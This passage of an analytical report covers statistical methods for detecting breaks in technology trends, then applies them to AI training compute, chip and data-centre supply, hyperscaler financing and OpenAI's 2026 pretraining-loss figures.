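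The two methods give different results when growth in production speeds up or slows down. Lafond and colleagues estimate that, for solar modules, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.32 a year and each unit of that rise lowered the logarithm of cost by 0.38, which makes a cost trend of −0.12 a year. If cumulative production grew half as fast, the cost trend would halve too, but the experience curve would not change. The slowdown would look like a break to an observer who plots cost against time, while one who plots cost against production would see ordinary progress and could look for the cause in the market. Lafond and colleagues caution that the link between production and cost may not be entirely causal, since cheaper products also sell more.

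### Change-point tests

A change-point test looks back over a whole series for a bend. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fit one straight line to the logarithm of the series and add up the squared misses.
2. Choose a candidate date and fit two lines that meet there.
3. Repeat this for every candidate date and keep the one with the smallest misses.
4. Check whether the two lines fit better by more than their extra flexibility would produce by chance.

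*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) gives a two-line model that also suits technology data. The level is α + βt before the date T and α + βt + δ(t − T) after it, where δ is the change in slope.

Step 4 matters because two lines always fit at least as well as one. A common method, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of ln n for each extra parameter, where n is the number of data points. With 20 points, the penalty for the two extra parameters (δ and T) is 2 × ln 20, or 6.0, so two lines score better than one only if they reduce the squared misses by at least 26%. With 40 points, the required reduction is 17%.

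Economists more often compare the best improvement with a threshold. The threshold must be higher than for a date chosen in advance, because searching many dates makes a large improvement by chance more likely. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts such tests among three major advances of the preceding fifteen years. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have also searched for accelerations in AI capability scores, and a later section covers their work.

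Tests for a break in trend are weakest at the end of a series, where a forecaster most needs them. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) explains that most analysts exclude the first and last 15% of the data because the usual test is unreliable there. On a 40-year record, they therefore cannot identify a break in the latest six years.

The date of a break is uncertain even when the break is in the middle of the series. The fitted trend lines can tilt slightly to make up for a bend placed a few years too early or too late, so several dates fit almost equally well. Small breaks are even harder to date. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (Baek, 2018) shows that the best-fitting dates for small breaks cluster at the two ends of the sample, wherever the true break is. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about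 the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018) reports that standard confidence intervals contain the true date less often than they should unless the break is large.

Breaks are even harder to identify when a series follows a random walk, because its shocks are permanent and a few bad years in a row can look like a change in trend. A test that treats each year's deviation from the trend as independent will find too many breaks in such a series. Hansen's review covers ways to distinguish a random walk from a trend with a break, but most of Farmer and Lafond's series were much too short for such tests to work.

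### Forty years of arguing about productivity

Specialists can take years to agree that a trend has broken, even with quarterly data, as they did with American productivity in the 1990s. Growth in output per worker picked up in about 1995. According to van Norden's review, in 1998 economists still attributed the rise to the business cycle, and professional forecasters made little change to their long-run estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. Later tests dated the change anywhere from 1994 to 1998.

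Combining several series should reduce the noise. Kahn and Rich combined them in a model that, by their account, would have detected the change within about six quarters. But the model's later estimates were unstable, partly because statistical agencies revise their data. In September 2006 it gave a probability of well under 10% that the economy had been in a slow-growth state early that year. By December 2008 its estimate for the same quarter was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was under 60%.

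An earlier slowdown took even longer to recognise. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, estimates that the underlying growth rate halved, most likely in the early 1970s. For up to three decades afterwards, households and firms behaved as if it had not. The date remains in dispute, because much of the other recent work puts the slowdown in the 2000s and Hansen found no break in the early 1970s. Under the formula above, a halved rate is the kind of break that takes longest to detect.

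### S-curves fitted too early

Many forecasters expect growth to follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The standard version, the logistic curve, follows the equation

growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y is the current level, L the ceiling and k the early growth rate. The term in brackets is the only one that contains the ceiling, and early on it is almost exactly 1.

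Suppose a quantity initially doubles every two years, so its early logarithmic growth rate, k, is about 0.35 a year. At 5% of its ceiling, it grows at a rate of 0.329. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the rate at the same level would be 0.345. The difference is 0.016 a year, while typical noise for such a technology is about 0.26. Growth doesn't fall to half its early rate until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and even a sudden halving would take many years to show in data that noisy.

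*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect early data may not reveal where a trend will level off. It constructs S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then start to slow. Such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, so early measurements cannot distinguish them, however many are taken. Something similar can happen in practice if a product's first buyers behave differently from later ones. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) assumes the logistic form is correct and still finds an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data stop before the late stage.

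The errors also tend to go in one direction. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated midpoint stayed close to the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. Estimated ceilings tend towards twice the current level. Forecasts of oil production had the same fault. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American output would peak around 1970, which it did, and that world output would peak between 1985 and 2000. World output kept rising, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak. In July 2020 a paper predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

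Researchers disagree about whether early fits are worth making. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some reject estimating an S-curve's ceiling before its midpoint. It also describes how Debecker and Modis fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and tabulated the uncertainty for a given amount of data and noise. The two positions are compatible, since an early estimate can reflect its uncertainty if its range is wide enough. But the tables apply only if the real process is logistic, which early data cannot establish. The review advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a lower bound.

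Outside knowledge, such as the fact that a disease cannot infect more people than there are, helps more than better fitting. Sandberg and colleagues also estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points before its midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the early growth rate and 1.04 when they did. These results are less encouraging than they look, because they had restricted the ceiling to between 0 and 2, which put the true value in the middle of the allowed range.

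### How often progress stops

If a series shows no break yet, the record of other technologies gives a rough idea of the risk of one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines eleven long series, including land speed, bridge spans, the fuel efficiency of tractors and the energy of particle accelerators. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. The periods of progress ranged from 5 to 78 years.

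Those averages amount to about 460 years of progress with 18 plateaus, or about one every 26 years. The risk of a plateau starting was therefore about 4% in each year of progress, or one in three over a decade. The series spent about 45% of their time on plateaus, most of which ended. Superconducting temperature stalled for 27 years after 1988, and structure heights for 46 years after 1963, before each rose again.

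These figures are rough. AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye and took the series from a book and from its own search for sudden jumps. Most of the series are averages or records of performance. A record can stand for decades because nobody is trying to beat it, and several plateaus coincide with the Second World War, when researchers had other priorities. Farmer and Lafond's cost data showed steadier trends, perhaps because a product that many companies sell attracts steadier effort than a record.

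### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has

Another approach uses only the trend's age. In 1993 the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed that the chance of something lasting for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). By this rule, a trend has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it already has.

Astral Codex Ten applies this rule, under the name Lindy's Law, to AI progress, for readers who don't trust any detailed model of it. The trend is seven years old, counting from 2019, so the chance that it lasts at least two more years is 1/(1 + 2/7), or 78%. The essay says the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but seven is the median. The average under this rule is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.

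Gott argues that an observer is unlikely to arrive at a special moment, and so is equally likely to be at any point in a thing's life. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepts this premise but shows that Gott's prediction does not follow from it. Gott's formula is correct when the observer does not know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last, and Gott's argument contains no information about that.

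Using Gott's rule amounts to assuming that something's risk of ending in the next year is about one divided by its present age in years. This is reasonable only if the thing has no identifiable time scale of its own. Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the championship since 1917 and next won it in 2005. Gott's rule gave the team a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while treating it as one of about thirty teams with equal chances each year gives 26%.

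For a seven-year-old trend, the rule gives a 22% risk over two years, much higher than the roughly 8% implied by the AI Impacts series' rate of 4% a year. The two estimates agree for a trend about 26 years old. The rule's result also depends on the start date chosen for the trend. If AI's trend began in 2012, when neural networks first won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the risk falls to 12.5%.

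The duration rule is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the trend, and specific knowledge can give a much better estimate. In February 2001, clock speeds had been rising for about thirty years, so the rule would have put the chance of a break by 2004 at 3/33, or 9%. Gelsinger's power calculation that month was a reason to put it far higher.

### Warning signs borrowed from ecology

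Some natural systems, such as lakes, fisheries and ocean currents, can tip suddenly from one state to another. Researchers look for early warnings in how these systems recover from small disturbances. In the simplest model, each year's deviation from normal is *a* times the previous year's, plus a random shock. As a tipping point approaches, recovery slows and *a* moves towards 1. This raises both the autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements), which equals *a*, and the variance, which is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). When *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold.

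Technology trends don't fit this model well. It requires a normal state to which the system returns, but in Farmer and Lafond's random walk a shock to the level never fades. The coefficient a is already 1 while the trend holds, and so has no room to rise. Yearly averaging of prices, which is common in technology data, also creates autocorrelation unrelated to an approaching break.

The data are also too short. In simulations of an Atlantic ocean current, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) finds that detecting a rise in autocorrelation could take a window of about 75 years, far longer than most technology records, though a shorter window is enough to detect a rise in variance. Analysts usually calculate these statistics in a moving window. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* notes that the choice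 of window can affect the result, and that filling gaps by interpolation adds false autocorrelation.

The same paper explains that the method works only if the system moves gradually towards its tipping point, so it gives no warning of a collapse caused by a large outside shock. *Early warning signals* (2013) argues that accepting more false alarms can be sensible when a missed collapse would be very damaging. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable variation elsewhere in a system can hide the rise in both statistics, so a quiet series does not rule out an approaching collapse.

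## AI training compute: what sustains its growth

The modern record of AI training covers only about fifteen years, too short for most statistical tests, but it already contains one break in the trend of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reports that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

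Most of this growth came from using more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014 researchers typically trained on one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), and by 2016 on 10 to 100. New training methods and faster links between chips then raised the number of chips much further. OpenAI expected cost to limit the growth eventually. But the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and the company thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

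Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when cost would end it:

1. Compute grew tenfold in a little under a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. A large technology company could spend perhaps $20 billion on one run, and the American government perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of the country's output.
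3. At that pace, a company would reach its ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6.
4. If special hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last about ten years.

Carey's formula in the first step contains a small error. The correct figures are about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which makes the ceilings arrive a few months earlier. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware.

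The rapid growth in AI training compute ended around 2018. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the three years before. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, still warned that the old rate could not last long, but their own figures show that it was already over. They put a large 2020 model at 600,000 times the training compute of the 2012 network. That is twice AlphaGo Zero's multiple, or one doubling, where the old rate would have produced about nine.

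Carey's warning therefore came only shortly before the trend ended. He had described his dates as upper bounds, and a training run cost about $10 million when the trend ended, far below the $20 billion ceiling.

### How later estimates replaced it

In 2024 Epoch AI ran a change-point test on the training compute of the ten largest models at each date. Two trend lines, with a bend in about 2018, fitted the data better than one in nearly all of 1,000 resamplings. After the bend, compute grew about 4.2-fold a year.

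The result depends on which models are included. Epoch left out AlphaGo Zero and a related system because they used most of their compute to simulate games. With both included, the later growth rate is 3.3-fold a year. For all notable models, not only the largest, a single rate of about 4.1-fold a year fits the data from 2010 to 2024, and the test does not clearly support a break in the trend.

Training compute may have doubled every 3.4 months because early experiments used far less computing power than was already on sale. Researchers could scale up quickly with existing chips until runs passed about 10²² operations and needed large, purpose-built clusters. Epoch is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, the 3.4-month doubling depended on a one-time gain, and OpenAI's own account of growing chip counts contained the evidence.

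Language models went through a similar catch-up. Their training compute grew about 9.5-fold a year from 2017 until around mid-2020, when they became the largest models in the field and growth slowed to about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI currently estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training them rises 3.5-fold a year.

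These later rates have worked fairly well as forecasts. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Fourfold growth a year from there gives about 10²⁵ by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵.

The series has since become hard to track. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, runs nearly ten times larger should exist by the end of 2026. But developers now disclose little about their biggest models, so a break in the trend this year might not show in the headline series until long afterwards.

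A single company's record can also mislead. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought strong growth could resume because OpenAI's computing capacity had grown relative to the size of its training runs.

### The components of growth

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give compute growth of 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold measured directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one component.

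| Component | Latest estimate | One-off gain? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | ×1.69 a year | No | Money and chip supply |
| Speed per chip, same precision | ×1.36 a year | No | Slower progress in chipmaking |
| Lower numerical precision | Up to ×16 in ten years | Yes | Unstable training |
| Length of run | ×1.4 to ×1.5 a year | Yes | Better technology arriving during the run |
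| Share of a company's chips in one run | About 10% of research compute for all final runs (OpenAI, 2024) | Yes | 100% |

#### Length of run

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date must choose when to start training. A longer training run does more arithmetic, but it starts earlier, with worse chips and methods. If technology improves by a factor g each year, the value of a run of T years is proportional to T × g^(−T), which is highest when T = 1 / ln g.

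Epoch AI uses improvement rates of about 3-fold a year for training methods and 1.35-fold for hardware. Their product, g = 4.05, gives a best training run length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's range is 6 to 14 months, mainly because the rate of progress in methods is so uncertain. The length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

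Training runs can get only so much longer, much as designers could cut the number of gate delays in a processor's clock cycle only so far. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

#### Numerical precision

Arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits is faster but less exact, and neural networks tolerate the lost precision surprisingly well. According to Patel (2024), Nvidia credited shorter number formats with a factor of up to 16 in the 1,000-fold speedup of its chips over ten years, while the move from 28- to 5-nanometre manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5. Epoch AI finds that chips speed up by 36% a year when precision is held at 16 bits.

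Developers have moved from training with 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and are beginning to use 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that 8 bits could become standard by around 2028, with 4 bits perhaps next, though training with 4 bits is still unstable. Halving the number of bits twice, from 16 to 4, might increase speed fourfold.

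OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted an addition as one operation regardless of its precision, so switching to lower-precision numbers appears as growth in measured compute even though each operation does less.

#### Share of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and generating training data. In 2025 the company divided its computing about evenly between research and inference (running trained models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still took a tenth of research computing, they used about 5% of the company's total.

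In principle, OpenAI could multiply that share twentyfold, but only by stopping its experiments and turning away its customers. In practice, it could raise the share by less, and it could make that gain only once.

### When a run would need everything

Suppose that the largest run takes 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, that runs grow 4.5-fold a year and that capacity grows 2.5-fold. The 5% is purely illustrative. Each year the run's share rises by a factor of 4.5 / 2.5, or 1.8:

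| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world capacity | 5% | 9% | 16% | 29% | 52% | 94% |

If a training run starts at 5% of the world's computing capacity and that share grows 1.8-fold a year, a run would need all of it after ln 20 / ln 1.8, or 5.1 years. Starting from 1% would take 7.8 years, so a fivefold error in the starting share moves the date by less than three years. The growth rates matter more. If runs grew 3.5-fold a year because they had stopped getting longer, reaching full capacity from 5% would take 8.9 years.

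Companies would run up against the world's supply of AI chips sooner than single training runs would. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the two years before, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and both kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's stock kept tripling, they would use 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

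After that they could grow only as fast as world capacity, which depends on spending and on how much computing power each dollar buys. Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies is rising about 70% a year, and *Trends in AI* puts the rise in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.5-fold annual growth, which matches the measured growth in computing power sold. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also covers buildings and work unrelated to AI.

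Sustaining 4.5-fold growth in world capacity would require spending to triple every year. It would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029, around 8% of world output. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. This argument has the same form as Carey's and also gives an upper bound.

### Chips and their parts

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July 2026, so buyers may have been waiting for them. In the next quarter, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it ships for Google, which is a reason for optimism,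 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Pauses in the growth of performance per dollar are normal between chip generations. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Anyone judging the trend on two or three quarters of data would often mistake a pause for the end of the trend.

An AI chip combines three scarce components: logic made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins them on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers bought over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

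Packaging ran short first, from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC, which does most of it, raised its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the shortage eased. Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory suppliers were effectively sold out and that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the lithography machines, at one of the suppliers, SK Hynix.

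Advanced logic has been easier to get because AI chip designers could outbid makers of phones and computers for it. They can do this only until AI takes most of the supply. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer process than its Blackwell chips, and Epoch expects logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

### Sites, power and construction time

A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt.

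Because data centers take a long time to build, growth over the next two years can be partly predicted. In November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. That increase over fourteen months amounts to a doubling every eleven months, much slower than the recent pace.

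That is a mild warning, because plans published now leave out some of what companies will build. In June 2026, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, and its November estimate was already a third higher. Companies can add chips to an existing site much faster than they can build a new one. The June list also showed no larger site opening before October 2027, so a flat record for most of 2027 would not be surprising.

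Power supply may be harder to expand quickly than chip supply. A new site needs a grid connection and sometimes new transmission lines, which require permits and land along their route. Spending more money shortens that process less reliably than it adds machines to a factory.

### Spending against income

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle own most of the large sites and have paid for them mainly from the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' finances from 2023 to early 2026 and found capital spending growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take about a quarter depending on the years used. Oracle's spending had already exceeded its cash flow, and Microsoft's would not until 2028.

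Cloud companies' ratio of capital spending to cash flow doubles in about two years, whereas the drug industry's ratio of research spending to income took about sixty years to double.

The companies building data centres remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they need outside money to keep building. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

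Researchers and financiers disagree about how soon financing will limit the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, called capital the main bottleneck and cited the Nvidia chief executive's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Companies that borrow to buy chips have reason to stress the shortage of capital. The evidence so far supports Epoch's conclusion, as analysts' forecasts of 2026 capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

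AI revenue has also grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing. That spending has been growing fourfold a year, so revenue has to keep growing very fast to cover it.

Share prices are a much noisier signal. Like hard disk prices after the Thai floods, they reflect market conditions as well as the technology. A fall in AI share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling new shares. It becomes a warning sign for growth in training compute if companies then cancel chip orders or planned data centre sites.

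The warning levels below are judgements, chosen so that an ordinary pause between chip generations would not reach them.

| Signal | Closest past case | Reading that would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter | Clock speed after 2002 | Growth below 1.5-fold over a full year while Rubin ships in volume |
| Memory and packaging | Purified silicon | Still sold out a year after the new production lines open |
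| Length of run | Gate delays per cycle | Runs reach nine months and developers do not add chips faster |
| Site construction | Heat-assisted disks | The sites due in late 2027 slip by a year or more |
| Grid connections | Heat-assisted disks | Finished buildings with installed chips wait for power |
| Capital spending and cash flow | Drug research, but far faster | Companies cut spending plans while the rental price of chips falls |

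The 1.5-fold level for chip sales roughly matches the yearly gain in performance per dollar, so if sales grew no faster than that, spending on chips would have stopped rising.

### A shortage or a lasting limit

Demand for computing appeared to exceed supply in 2026. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up. Buyers who offer to finance a supplier's factory are committing more than the airlines that reserved places in Boeing's queue. The packaging shortage ended within about a year once TSMC expanded, and the silicon shortage ended when new plants opened. On this reading, memory becomes easier to get around 2028 and growth continues.

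The case for a lasting limit is that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of everything they use, so it holds even if no single part stays scarce. Longer runs, lower-precision number formats and a larger share of the world's chips have helped to make up the difference, but each has a limit. Once all three reach their limits, the largest runs can grow only about as fast as the world's computing capacity.

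Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to the investment company Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the computing power added each year would then grow by only 49% annually. Total capacity would grow faster, about 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending and 1.7-fold in the second, because the existing chips would still be running.

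Forecasts of a plateau in spending deserve some suspicion, because analysts had to revise the 2026 figure so far in six months and the International Energy Agency's scenarios so often showed solar installations levelling off. But growth in training compute could slow without a plateau, since even a 70% annual rise in spending would support only 2.5-fold annual growth in compute.

The shortage explanation fits the next year or two better, while the limit explanation is more persuasive from about 2028. *Trends in AI* still projects that the main trends will continue through 2030, while Epoch's May analysis projects that the leading companies will use up their headroom within a few years. Either date could be wrong by several years, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the biggest training runs are.

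If growth in training compute fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, that would be a clear break in the trend, but compute would still double every nine months, far faster than transistor counts ever did. On a logarithmic scale, the annual growth rate would fall by a little over two fifths, compared with about three quarters for clock speed.

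## AI pretraining loss and capability scores: breaks upward

Growth in training compute may slow within a few years, but AI models have recently begun improving faster on two measures. Capability scores began rising faster in 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026. In both years, some well-informed people were predicting a slowdown.

### What pretraining loss measures

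Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards it for good results, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or code that runs.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss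 is 0.73. Researchers also call this log-perplexity.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

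| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Loss can't fall to zero because no model can reliably predict the arbitrary choices in a text, such as the name a programmer gives to a variable. Nobody has calculated how low the loss on OpenAI's test text could go.

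### The reports of a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by posting that there was no wall. In December Sutskever told a research conference that the supply of training text was running out because there is only one internet.

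The reports of a stall rested on thin evidence, mainly unnamed employees' impressions and one prominent researcher's judgement, and none of the companies published its losses. OpenAI's 2026 figures now allow a partial check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from almost three years later, differ little in loss, so the reported stall was real.

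But the larger run had lowered the loss after all. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model, and Epoch AI argues that this was because the later stages of training, which need a lot of testing and carefully made data, are hard to scale up on a large new model, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon. On this account, the flat line from 2023 to 2025 came from a choice about where to spend time and compute, not from a limit on pretraining.

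### Seven times faster, or four, or ten

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used OpenAI's data to look for a break. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, new models' loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

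The factor of seven depends heavily on how the earlier trend is drawn. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08 in a year or less, about the same as the total drop from 2022 to early 2026 at a rate of 0.022 a year. Nearly all of the progress in the slow period therefore came in its first step, and the 2026 rate is at most about twice as fast as that step. Both baselines are weak, since one rests on only two models and the other on a line drawn through one drop and three flat years.

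The break also falls in the last fifth of the record, where change-point tests are weakest. With about a dozen points, two lines score better than one on the Bayesian information criterion only if they reduce the sum of squared errors by roughly a third or more.

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the loss figures may not correct for this. If the new method produces fewer tokens, each one carries more information on average and is harder to predict. A file with a total loss of 1,000 has an average loss of 0.91 per token when split into 1,100 tokens and 0.95 when split into 1,050, even though the total is the same. An uncorrected change of this kind would make the flat years look flatter than they were. It wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its method again.

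The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. The sample also contains only code, so a model trained on more code could improve on this test without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data.

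### A backlog or faster research

The acceleration could mean that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

A rival explanation requires no change in the speed of research. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains together. Over those two years OpenAI gained a lot of computing power that its pretraining runs had not yet used. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared close to the bend in METR's chart. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five to six months later, long enough for another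 large training run of three to four months.

gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. The GPT-4.5 result supports it, since part of the 2026 improvement only brought the loss of OpenAI's main models down to a level the company had already reached a year earlier with a more expensive one.

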